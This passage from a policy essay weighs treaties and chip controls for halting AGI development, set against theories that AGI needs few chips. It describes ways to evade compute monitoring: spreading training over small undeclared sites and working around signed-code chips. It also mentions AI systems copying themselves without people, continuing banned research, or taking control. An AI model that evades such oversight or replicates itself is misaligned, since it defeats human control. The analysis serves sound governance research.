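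The Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, which is a serious weakness. While the United States and China are its only members, either can block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the convention's own council votes to stop it. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but the other side still wouldn't know what was in the building. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or a military attack on the data centre, whether or not the country concerned had joined the agreement.

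### Looser caps and existing laws

Other proposals would allow much larger training runs. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the threshold for a ban in the draft treaty and more than anyone had used when it was written. It would also limit how fast an AI system may run to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. This second cap addresses a gap in training limits, since a model can become more capable by reasoning for longer without further training.

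Aguirre would enforce the caps largely through the chips. A chip could be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Its response time could also show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within that time can be at most 150 kilometres from the sender. Because there are so few chip makers, he argues, governments would need only a handful of companies to cooperate. He wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and doubts that they would stop AGI unless they were quite low. To discourage AGI, he relies on regulation and on making developers strictly liable for any harm their systems do.

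Current laws use compute thresholds only to decide which developers have extra duties. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, and the largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A similar law in New York uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

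| Amount of training compute | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Scher and colleagues | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Testing, security and incident reports |
| 10²⁵ | Aguirre | Reporting of compute |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Published information and incident reports |
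| 10²⁷ | Aguirre | Ban |

The draft treaty would ban training any of the models on which the European and American laws impose these duties. The laws also rely on developers to calculate their own training compute, and nobody inspects data centres to check the figures. Governments get some practice in defining and counting FLOP under these laws, but they don't learn whether one country could verify what another was doing.

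### Why monitoring suits the central view

If AGI needs training runs at least as large as those of 2025, inspectors can miss many chips and still succeed. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 1,000 years on 16 undeclared H100s and 16 years on 1,000. Finishing within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, and clusters that large are the easiest to detect from satellite images, electricity records and sales records. Most of the world's AI computing power is also in relatively few large data centres, so the coalition could start monitoring most of it within days, even if the search for small clusters took years.

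Chip controls have another advantage over controls on finished models. According to *The Closing Window*, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte and fit on a cheap disk. A company that has trained a dangerous model can't prove to a foreign government that it has deleted every copy, so a ban on training has to take effect before such a model exists.

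That condition may already be close to failing. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought that running existing AI systems would do little to bring superintelligence nearer, so they let companies keep using them. METR later attributed most of a doubling in the pace of research at Anthropic to the use of AI, which makes that view harder to maintain. If the models of late 2026 can do a large part of AI research, the coalition would have to monitor what models do as well as what developers train. It would also have to watch even small clusters that could run such a model. Scher and colleagues expect that kind of monitoring to be much harder, and perhaps impossible.

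### What governments could not undo

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and longer reasoning; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI systems that can survive and copy themselves without people |
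| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; the influence of AI companies; refusal of international inspection; lack of deterrence |

Most of the reversible problems are political, because a government that refuses inspectors this year can admit them next year. A published method, however, can't be made secret again. The ratings are one author's judgement, and he has a stake in showing that governments should act soon. His two highest ratings for technical change are still easy to defend, since it is hard to think of a useful, widely known algorithm that was later lost.

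Barnett says a training limit works only while models below it are harmless and dangerous models need a large, monitored cluster. As methods improve, developers could train a dangerous model within the limit. The coalition could lower the limit if it noticed in time. With further progress, small undeclared clusters would be enough, and lowering the limit would no longer help. Developers could get around monitoring sooner by spreading one large training run over many small sites. The coalition could then limit the memory in undeclared clusters or reduce their permitted size, but either step would bring inspectors into more homes, offices and universities.

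Scher and colleagues admit all this. They think the agreement would probably work if governments adopted it soon, but a delay or a new paradigm could undermine it. Aguirre likewise expects caps on compute to become harder to maintain as hardware and algorithms improve.

### How quickly a training limit wears out

A simple calculation shows how long a gap in computing power might last. Suppose an ability now requires *R* times as much compute as somebody has, and better methods divide the requirement by *g* every year. The gap closes in

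ln *R* / ln *g* years

A consumer GPU that does 10¹⁴ FLOP per second can do about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in a year. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so *R* is about 160,000. At the lowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, the compute needed falls threefold each year, and after about 11 years one such GPU could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in a year. At the highest rate, sixtyfold, it could do so after about three. The table adds two limits from the draft treaty, both of which would fail earlier.

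| What matches Grok 4's training | Gap now | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest permitted run (10²⁴ FLOP) | 500 | 5.7 years | 1.5 years |
| A year on 16 H100s (5 × 10²³ FLOP) | 1,000 | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| A year on one consumer GPU (3 × 10²¹ FLOP) | 160,000 | 10.9 years | 2.9 years |

These figures show when someone could reproduce the abilities of Grok 4, a leading model from 2025. Grok 4 was evidently not a superintelligence, and companies have trained much stronger models since. If a truly dangerous system needed 100 times as much compute as Grok 4 with today's methods, each date would be about four years later at the lower rate and one year later at the higher.

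The two rates also measure different things. The threefold rate comes from studies of how well language models predict text, and measures how much the compute needed to reach the same accuracy fell over the years. The sixtyfold rate measures how much less compute developers need to match a score on broad tests of ability after somebody else has reached it. Developers who are catching up can use better data and train their models on the output of stronger ones. This helps them reproduce Grok 4, but it wouldn't help anyone go beyond the best existing model. The lower rate is therefore the better guide for a treaty that lets people keep using current systems and tries to prevent more powerful ones.

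Neither rate would necessarily continue under the treaty. If nobody may train above 10²⁴ FLOP, the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced to larger training runs would stop growing. Those gains were never very large for someone with a single GPU. The draft would also restrict research on better methods. If these measures cut progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the consumer GPU would need about 30 years instead of 11.

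Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. Treaty members could respond to steady progress by lowering the limits each year, because they would see it coming. They would have much less time to react to a single large improvement, especially if its discoverer kept it secret. AI systems still permitted to run might also continue the research that people had agreed to stop.

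### After a new paradigm

The calculation assumes that better methods arrive gradually and work on the same kind of model. Byrnes expects a sudden change to a different kind of model. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that once researchers have developed the new method, tens of thousands of groups and individuals around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. He thinks it would be "only marginally helpful" for governments to know where all the giant data centres are and what code they run. By comparison, the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities, all in countries whose governments have agreed to the inspections.

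His guess for the new method, about 2 × 10²² FLOP, is a fiftieth of the amount the draft treaty bans. A run that size would need approval, but a group that didn't ask for it could finish in about two weeks on 16 H100s, which it wouldn't have had to declare. Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain implies about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for twenty years of experience, and even that would take the same chips only a little over a year.

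The coalition could try to lower the limit on undeclared clusters. Under the current limit, the largest cluster that can go undeclared would take two years to reach the banned amount of training. For a run of 2 × 10²² FLOP to take that long, states would have to register anything faster than about a third of an H100, which is roughly three of the consumer GPUs in the calculation above. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

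But Byrnes's figure is for a mature method. If the first version were 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, as in the example based on Greenblatt's view, training it would take several hundred times more compute than the treaty allows, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding the site. Even if they stopped that run, the method's inventors could keep improving it in experiments below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval under the training rules, until a full run could fit on unmonitored chips.

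Monitoring large data centres could still be useful after that. Byrnes expects that the world's chips could run hundreds of millions of AGIs at human speed. If governments controlled most of those chips and could switch them off, an AGI trained at home would have less hardware to copy itself onto. But its maker would already have it, and the agreement is meant to prevent even one superintelligence, on the expectation that people couldn't contain it afterwards.

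## Restricting research as well as chips

Chip limits hold AI back only while people can't do much with the chips they still have. Better methods let them do more every year, so a halt meant to last for decades has to slow research as well. On the central view, research restrictions keep chip limits effective for longer, by almost 20 years in the earlier consumer GPU example. On the irrelevance view, a few ordinary chips may be enough for AGI soon after somebody understands the new method, so restricting research is almost the only way to delay AGI.

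The two views differ on which research to restrict. On the central view, the dangerous work is whatever makes large models cheaper or better, such as new training methods, better data and more efficient chips. On the irrelevance view, the dangerous work is theory, toy models of new learning rules and studies of how the cortex learns. A government that believed the central view might close the LLM companies' research departments and leave alone the work that worries Byrnes most. A government that believed the irrelevance view would have to interfere with neuroscience, which people also need to treat brain diseases.

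### What the draft treaty would restrict

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a halt would fail without it. Their draft treaty covers only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs, since a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity and is easier to hide. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

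A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research may continue under monitoring and which is prohibited. Member states would have to prevent prohibited research, and could not fund, teach or publish it themselves. Each state would also need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. Anyone who made a prohibited discovery by accident could report it to the agency through a secure channel.

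The draft is less clear about new paradigms. The treaty text covers research in "other artificial intelligence paradigms" without further conditions, while the commentary only keeps open the possibility of restricting such research if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. The commentary mentions brain-inspired AI, connectomics (mapping the brain's wiring), fast genetic algorithms (which improve programs by simulated evolution), and older kinds of AI built from explicit rules. Scher and colleagues expect other paradigms to need far less computing power than deep learning, so one of them could undermine the agreement.

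If Byrnes is right that only 0 to 30 person-years will separate the new method's first impressive result from superintelligence, a coalition that waits until a paradigm looks promising will probably act too late. If the coalition instead restricts every paradigm from the start, it will have to decide which studies of animal learning count as AI research. Governments could find either choice hard to defend.

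### How many people would inspectors have to watch?

Scher and colleagues think governments could verify a research ban partly because few people can do the research. They estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. By their estimate, leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to develop a leading model with a huge computing budget. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and perhaps tens of millions know the basics of the subject.

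All these counts are based on how people build AI now. Managing a training run on 100,000 chips is a rare skill, but someone working on a toy model doesn't need it. If the decisive work turns out to be theory or neuroscience, many of the people who matter may never have worked for an AI company or attended an AI conference. There wouldn't necessarily be more of them. The annual meeting of the Society for Neuroscience, for example, usually draws over 20,000 people, which is within the range that Scher and colleagues consider manageable. Finding out which of them are doing dangerous work is harder.

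Suppose 100,000 people work in the relevant sciences and 20 of them are close to the new method. Inspectors interview everyone, correctly identifying 90% of the 20 and wrongly flagging 1% of the others. They would flag 18 of the people they are looking for and about 1,000 others. Now suppose AI companies have 5,000 technical staff, 1,000 of whom are secretly continuing prohibited research. Equally accurate interviews would flag 900 of those 1,000 and only 40 others. For the scientists, even 90% is optimistic, because some of the 20 may not realise that their work leads to AGI.

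Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a secret project with many researchers and chips, but that an alternative paradigm might need only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

### Ways to check that research has stopped

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines verification in more detail, without taking a position on which research to prohibit. It considers three kinds of violator: a secret government project, a known AI company, and academics or others with few resources. Scher expects this last group to make progress slowly or through a new paradigm, if at all. The group is a secondary worry on the central view but could be the main one on the irrelevance view.

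According to Scher, how easily governments can verify a ban depends largely on how much computing power the research takes. He regards a cluster of eight H100s, enough for about half of the innovations that Barnett studied, as effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to improve the best models have to run larger tests, which are easier to notice.

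The growing use of AI in research has mixed effects on efforts to restrict that research. An AI system is easy to copy and harder to find than a human researcher, especially if it is small enough to run on consumer hardware. But monitoring AI systems closely raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

Making the research illegal would also discourage it, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level, and calls the figure speculative. A fall of that size could still leave the most important research untouched. Suppose that 95% of today's effort goes into LLMs and 5% into looking for a different kind of learning program. If a ban ended all the LLM work and none of the rest, total effort would fall to 5%, within his range, but the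 search for a different kind of program would continue unchanged.

He lists 28 mechanisms and sorts them into four groups by what they target. The last column of the table covers a handful of theorists who work with ordinary computers.

| Target | Mechanisms | Example | Would it find the theorists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | Possibly, if someone who knows about the work reports it |
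| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated review of their code for prohibited research | Only if they work for such an organisation |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for unfamiliar methods | Only if they use those chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Keeping AI systems that can do AI research from spreading | No, but it could deny them useful help |

The chip mechanisms depend on the use of monitored computers. The mechanisms for declared organisations depend on inspectors already knowing where to look, and some work best in large teams. For example, one mechanism would require five or more employees from different departments to sign statements that no prohibited research was under way, which would make little sense for three friends with a shared theory.

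Whistleblowing also works better against large groups. If each member has an independent probability *q* of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* members does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With *q* at 2%, a project with 500 members would almost certainly be exposed within a year, while one with four members would have an 8% chance of exposure. Paying informants could raise *q*. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for informants and their families.

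Theorists who publish their work are much easier to find. The IAEA already searches the scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and inspectors could do the same for AI. Byrnes expects progress towards the new method to appear in public papers and code, so on his view inspectors would have plenty of material to search. But they would have to recognise a dangerous idea before it produced impressive results, and other people could already have copied it by then. Review before publication would prevent the copying, but reviewers would still have to recognise the idea as dangerous. For example, a reviewer in 2017 would have had to see the danger in a paper about machine translation.

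Reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods could catch a theoretical group later, when it tried to use its idea at scale. Scher considers this one of the most valuable mechanisms, because the largest clusters would be the easiest to monitor. It would work well if Greenblatt is right that a new method will be inefficient at first, but it would do almost nothing if ten unmonitored H100s are enough.

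Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Most AI research now takes both experts and chips, so inspectors can look for either. Once AI systems can do the research, a violator will need only the chips. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, neither of which depends on new technology, would work best against covert projects. Overall, he is unsure how easy verification would be.

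### Lasers and uranium

One participant in the LessWrong exchange claimed that the IAEA had heavily curtailed research into cheaper and more efficient ways to build nuclear weapons, and that governments could treat AI algorithms similarly. Another replied, with low confidence, that basic research which might one day make uranium enrichment cheap seems to be legal everywhere.

The example was laser enrichment, which scientists began to explore in the 1970s. The two main isotopes of uranium absorb slightly different colours of light, so a precisely tuned laser can excite only atoms of the isotope needed for a bomb. Electric fields or chemical reactions can then separate the excited atoms. According to this participant, the best-known method costs about as much as centrifuges or somewhat more. But physicists keep inventing new lasers, and nobody has proved that a cheap basement method is impossible.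 The participant remembered a book from the 1980s with a whole chapter on laser enrichment, which suggested further research but did not mention the danger. They thought the authorities would certainly visit anyone building a system to enrich kilograms of uranium, but that nobody would question the earlier steps.

The first participant agreed that this was roughly their view. The equivalent for AI would be to leave related computer science alone but send the authorities to anyone who tried to publish a technique that doubled training efficiency.

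International rules mostly support the second participant. The IAEA has no power to ban research. Under the Additional Protocol, a stricter inspection agreement from 1997, states must declare research and development on enrichment, even when it involves no nuclear material. The protocol exempts theoretical and basic scientific research, but experiments that enrich uranium are not exempt. In 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists at a state institute had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. Inspectors had not discovered the work at the time, and the IAEA investigated because South Korea had not declared it.

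American law, as written, goes further. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons or their material is secret from the moment someone produces it, unless the government decides otherwise. This "born secret" rule applies even to private researchers who have never seen a government document. In 2001 the U.S. Department of Energy used the act to classify parts of SILEX, a laser enrichment process that a private Australian company had developed. SILEX was by then a serious candidate for commercial use, so the case fits the pattern of governments restricting research when it is close to application.

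It is unclear whether American courts would accept a similar rule for AI. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never decided whether the born secret rule violates freedom of speech. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors from disclosing what is in their patent applications. Agencies have issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography, but the Act doesn't cover a theorist who posts an algorithm online without applying for a patent.

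Cryptography is probably the closest precedent, since it also concerns algorithms that anyone with a computer can use. Until 1996, US export controls treated strong encryption as a weapon. In a footnote to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that restrictions on an algorithm failed to stop it from spreading and that the courts struck them down as unconstitutional. If he means the encryption rules, he is right that the algorithms spread, but the legal history is less clear. A federal appeals court ruled against the rules in 1999 but withdrew its decision in order to rehear the case, and the government relaxed them before a final judgment.

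The nuclear comparison fails in a more basic way, because a cheap laser would not remove the need for uranium. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of the rare isotope. It makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, so even a perfect basement machine would need

25 kg / 0.007 ≈ 3,600 kg

of natural uranium. Governments could still watch mines, processing plants and sales. The participant who raised the example made the same point, saying that cheap enrichment would make non-proliferation substantially harder but probably not end it. If a new learning program runs on a gaming card, there is no comparable material left to control, since computers, electricity and text are everywhere.

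Governments would also have less time to react. After a discovery in laser physics, building and testing an enrichment machine still takes years and leaves traces, whereas people can run a learning program the day it is published. Leaving basic research free and intervening near application has worked for uranium partly because research and application are far apart, and partly because no cheap enrichment method has turned up. The same approach might work fairly well for LLMs, since a new idea usually takes expensive engineering to exploit, but it would be a poor fit for the kind of program Byrnes expects.

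### Is stigma enough?

The participant who proposed restricting algorithms did not think governments would need to pursue people working alone. They were about 85% confident that stopping large industrial investment would be enough, because they expected AGI to require such investment at some point in the coming decades. They also relied on stigma against AI. By default, they expected little of it, so investment would continue and would itself prevent regulation. But a world prepared to adopt something like the IAEA for AI would probably already disapprove strongly of building it. As long as that disapproval and the rules lasted, the world could be safe for a very long time. If they broke down, less time would remain than before, because related sciences would have advanced.

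Another participant disagreed because far more people want to improve AI than want to improve nuclear weapons. If governments shut down institutional research, many people would continue on their own, and stopping them would take more restrictions on speech and publishing. This participant also expected more progress from pure theory.

Relying on norms and incentives has some historical support. After the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists voluntarily avoided certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. Scher and colleagues cite both, and suggest that governments start by restricting the funding and publication of dangerous research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

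Both precedents concern people whom the organisers could identify. The biologists knew which experiments they had agreed to avoid, and the weapons scientists had worked for known institutes. Stigma would probably affect large companies most, because they depend on investors, customers and recruits. A theorist with a modest income and a private conviction has less to lose. Those who carried on despite the stigma might also be the people least worried about the danger, though they would be fewer and would find it harder to work together.

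The two participants disagreed less about policy than about technology. The participant who relied on stigma agreed that training efficiency could jump suddenly, and that guarding against this might be worth giving up substantial civil liberties. But this participant thought gradual progress was more likely, and wanted governments to take the basic precautions first. Someone who holds the irrelevance view expects the jump, so they must decide much earlier whether to give up those liberties.

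### Chips that run only approved code

The same participant proposed a technical way to extend controls beyond large data centres. AI chips costing more than $1,000 would run only programs digitally signed by an authority. The authority would sign each program it approved with a secret key. The chip would check the signature with a matching public key and would not run the program if even one character had been changed. Phones and games consoles already work in roughly this way, so the participant thought the rule would hardly change anyone's life. They thought it would be reasonably annoying for people who use such chips for purposes other than AI, but would not cost the economy much.

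Another participant thought this would be far more invasive than nuclear inspections, because it would limit what a great many people could do with their computers. They objected less strongly after considering that ordinary processors would remain unrestricted and that only a few chip makers would have legal duties. But they pointed out that no law requires phones to be locked, and that people who dislike locked phones can buy something else.

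The rule would still hinder training despite its exemption for ordinary processors, because they are slow. A desktop processor does very roughly 10¹² FLOP per second, about a hundredth of the speed of a powerful gaming card. If training takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, as Byrnes guesses, one PC would need more than 600 years. A thousand PCs could do it in about eight months if the work divided neatly among them, but that project would be much larger and more visible than one person's training run on a gaming card.

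The rule would also not affect the millions of cards that people already own. A price limit would become looser as chips improved, so regulators would have to replace it with a limit on performance. And many useful programs run other programs. If the authority approved the standard software for running Python code, users could give it any training code they liked. To prevent this, the authority would have to inspect every experiment that scientists wanted to run on such a chip, and be able to recognise unfamiliar learning rules.

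Scher lists a related measure, under which monitored chips would run only approved AI models. He notes that the closest precedent is the software that film and music companies use to prevent copying, which has a poor record. The locks on phones and consoles have worked better, although hobbyists have broken many of them.

A government that can decide which programs may run could also use that power against its critics. Scher warns that monitoring research could serve political repression or suppress legitimate science, and that well-meaning officials could do damage by applying the rules badly. He considers whistleblower programmes the least dangerous in this respect. Scher and colleagues answer the concern about government power by comparing it with the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence with little public oversight. They propose narrow powers,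 international control and transparency as safeguards. The comparison is persuasive if the restrictions would prevent superintelligence, but if they would miss the research that leads to it, people would lose some freedom and still face the danger.

### Campaigns against LLMs

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that campaigns to delay AGI focus far too much on LLMs and may even help the researchers he fears most, who are trying to invent a more powerful replacement. Those researchers can say that they don't like LLMs either and present themselves as allies. He says that almost everyone he can think of who does this work already describes it in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He believes that most of them are sincere but mistaken, and expects them to convince colleagues and regulators too.

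Byrnes links to several examples of such language. They support his claim about how researchers describe their work, but they don't show that campaigns against LLMs have brought these researchers money or political protection. He also recognises why campaigners talk about LLMs. He imagines them answering that people had warned about AGI as a future technology since Alan Turing, 75 years ago, and that hardly anyone listened until the warnings were about systems they could see for themselves. He has no real reply to this. He doesn't offer a legal remedy either, because he thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate toy models and public code that discussing it is a waste of time. He still thinks it is worth teaching people about the dangers of other kinds of AI, though he expects this to delay AGI only slightly.

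Other participants in these online discussions expect restrictions on data centres to discourage all AGI research, whatever the method. A law or treaty would show other governments, universities, donors and students choosing a career that society does not want anyone to build AGI. It could also commit legislators to further steps. One suggestion is for a first treaty to ban something specific and state that its purpose is to prevent AGI, so that members can later ban other things that threaten that purpose. Another commenter thought that banning LLMs might discourage investment in AGI more than their commercial failure would, but wasn't sure.

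Neither side has much evidence, and the effect probably depends on the reasons governments give. Senator Sanders justified his proposed moratorium on data centres by citing job losses and children's mental health as well as the danger of superintelligence. A researcher with a small brain-like program could say that the first two concerns didn't apply to their work. That argument would be harder to make against the draft treaty, which defines prohibited research by whether it leads towards superintelligence and mentions brain-inspired AI in its commentary.

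## Choosing policy while the question is open

Governments have to choose an AI policy before anyone knows whether current methods lead to AGI. Each main proposal works best if a particular answer is right, and some could do harm if that answer is wrong.

### Halting AI, or keeping the power to halt it

Scher and colleagues designed their treaty for deep learning, in which progress comes from large numbers of chips and better algorithms. They acknowledge that under the treaty the world would go without the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable.

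If AGI comes instead from a small, undiscovered learning program, countries would give up nearly as much for much less delay. The training limits would prevent better LLMs, which on this view are useful products and not the main danger. The restrictions on research could still cover the new program, but governments would find them hardest to enforce against the few theorists whose work mattered most.

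In *The Closing Window*, Barnett recommends steps that would let governments call a halt later, but he doesn't ask for one yet. Governments would find out where existing chips are and require new ones to report their location through a mechanism that owners can't switch off. They would encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep most of the hardware in a few large data centres. Export controls on chip-making machines would keep the number of factories small. Developers would have to report their models' abilities, their hardware and any serious incidents, and inspectors might work permanently at their sites, as they do at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could start by telling each other where their main data centres are.

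He wants governments to act early because nobody can say when it will be too late. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. This is a good argument for measures that cost little.

If the irrelevance view is right, governments would have wasted only a modest amount of money, but they would have kept the power to stop the wrong kind of AI development. Reports from large companies wouldn't reveal a small group's discovery, and a government with a complete register of chips might even feel safer than it was. The diplomatic contacts would be useful on either view, since officials who already exchange information about AI could also discuss a surprising result from a university.

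### Slowing down in public

Of the five options in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends Plan A, under which the United States and China let AI development continue slowly, rather than stop it, and inspect each other's work. Daniel Kokotajlo went through all five in an interview with Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. Under Plan D, American companies race as fast as they can. Under Plan C, they use part of their lead over China, which he puts at about six months, to proceed more carefully. Plan B adds measures to slow China against its will, from strict export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. Plan S shuts development down by international agreement.

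Plan A would separate data centres that serve customers from those used for new research and training. The customer data centres would have connections too slow for efficient training, and people's conversations with chatbots would stay as private as they are now. In the research and training centres, inspectors from several countries would ensure that all activity was recorded and published. Outside scientists could then debate whether a new training method was safe, and governments could agree to ban it. Other companies and countries could also copy the leading methods. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), spreading power in this way is one of the plan's aims. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as fundamentally an arms control deal.

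The plan assumes progress depends mainly on computing power. Governments would slow the improvement of algorithms and let most gains come from larger training runs, which inspectors can watch. The planners concede that ideas are hard to contain. If somebody discovered a new paradigm, any secret project would get it immediately, and nobody could undo that. The planners hope publication will make companies less eager to look for one, because no company could keep the profits to itself.

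A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought this would not address the greatest danger. He expects researchers to find a far more efficient learning algorithm, and he noted that most advances in AI, including the transformer, came from people who shared their results freely. He wanted criminal penalties for passing on advanced methods to anyone without a security clearance. A member of the project replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if they had enough political support.

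Another commenter asked what would happen under the reader's plan once such an algorithm existed. The American and Chinese governments would both know it, and each could run it in secret. The reader agreed that this would be very bad, and still put the probability of extinction within three years at 95%. Secrecy might delay the discovery, but neither he nor the project has a good answer for what to do afterward.

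In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, someone asked how the plan deals with a secret project rushing to build a brain-like system. Another person replied that there have been few sudden improvements that need far less computing power than leading systems, but that they would worry more if Plan A greatly increased the effort going into the search. The historical point is fair, but most of the evidence comes from a field that rewarded scale, so it is weaker for methods outside deep learning. Publishing all the leading companies' research might also help outsiders looking for a different approach.

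### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on threats instead of an agreement. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs at first, and as a last resort by bombing its data centres. Because every state would know this, none would try to dominate. Hendrycks et al. call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already roughly describes relations between the leading powers. To keep it stable, states would make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

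Hendrycks and colleagues would apply non-proliferation only to terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track uranium, protect the weights of powerful models from theft and encourage companies to detect dangerous uses. The great powers would continue to compete, and the United States would make more of its own chips.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises the plan even assuming that AGI needs large data centres. Threats of sabotage can lead to military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other covert interference, only the threat of missiles would remain, and that would be dangerously unstable.

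Deterrence requires something to threaten. A state could destroy all of its rival's large data centres without harming a project that used ten chips, and it might not know that the project existed. If the project were a handful of theorists, the state could threaten only the theorists themselves. It might also start a war over a data centre that was training a harmless chatbot. The plan therefore depends more heavily on the central view than Barnett's does, and a mistake would do more harm.

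### Resilience in place of non-proliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject most of this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy because factories and offices had to reorganise around it. They think non-proliferation would fail because the knowledge is already widespread and the cost of building capable models keeps falling. Enforcing it would require increasingly intrusive measures. It would also leave AI in the hands of a few companies, so a failure at one of them could do more damage.

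They would rather make society resilient, so that it can withstand harmful uses of AI and recover from them, whoever has the technology. For example, people already rely on email filters and browser warnings to stop fraudulent messages, and these work whether a person or an AI system wrote the message.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should prepare for misuse before dangerous AI abilities become widespread. When a leading company first builds a model with such an ability, few others can afford to do the same, but the cost then falls until almost anyone can. Toner calls the time in between an adaptation buffer. If a model can help design a virus, for instance, governments could use the buffer to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

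The length of the buffer depends on how quickly others catch up. In the earlier Grok 4 example, a single consumer GPU could reproduce the model's abilities after about 11 years at the slower rate of progress and three at the faster one. The faster rate is more relevant to Toner's argument, which is about people who copy an existing ability. Three years is enough to pass a law on DNA screening, but probably not to replace the old software in hospitals and power stations.

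If Byrnes is right, there may be hardly any buffer, because the new method would run on ordinary hardware soon after researchers understood it. If Greenblatt is right that early versions would be very inefficient, governments might still have several years. But they couldn't prepare for a particular ability without knowing what the first such system could do.

Many resilience measures work regardless of how AI is built. A laboratory can screen DNA orders without knowing whether an LLM or a brain-like program designed the sequence. But these measures assume that people can still defend themselves. If a superintelligence were trying to take control, better email filters wouldn't stop it. Resilience therefore suits people who are unsure which methods will lead to AGI but fairly confident that AI systems won't overpower us. For people who fear a takeover and are fairly confident about the methods,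 a chip treaty is a better fit.

### An illustration of expected delay

Suppose a limit on chips would delay AGI by nine years if current methods are central and by one year if they are irrelevant. If *w* is the probability that they are central, the expected delay is

9 × *w* + 1 × (1 − *w*) years

This gives 5 years at even odds and 2.6 years for someone who puts only 20% on the central view. These numbers are illustrative, not a forecast. The nine years come from the AI Futures model's run with an early halt, and the one year is an assumption. The table adds a case in which the limit comes late and delays AGI by three years on the central view.

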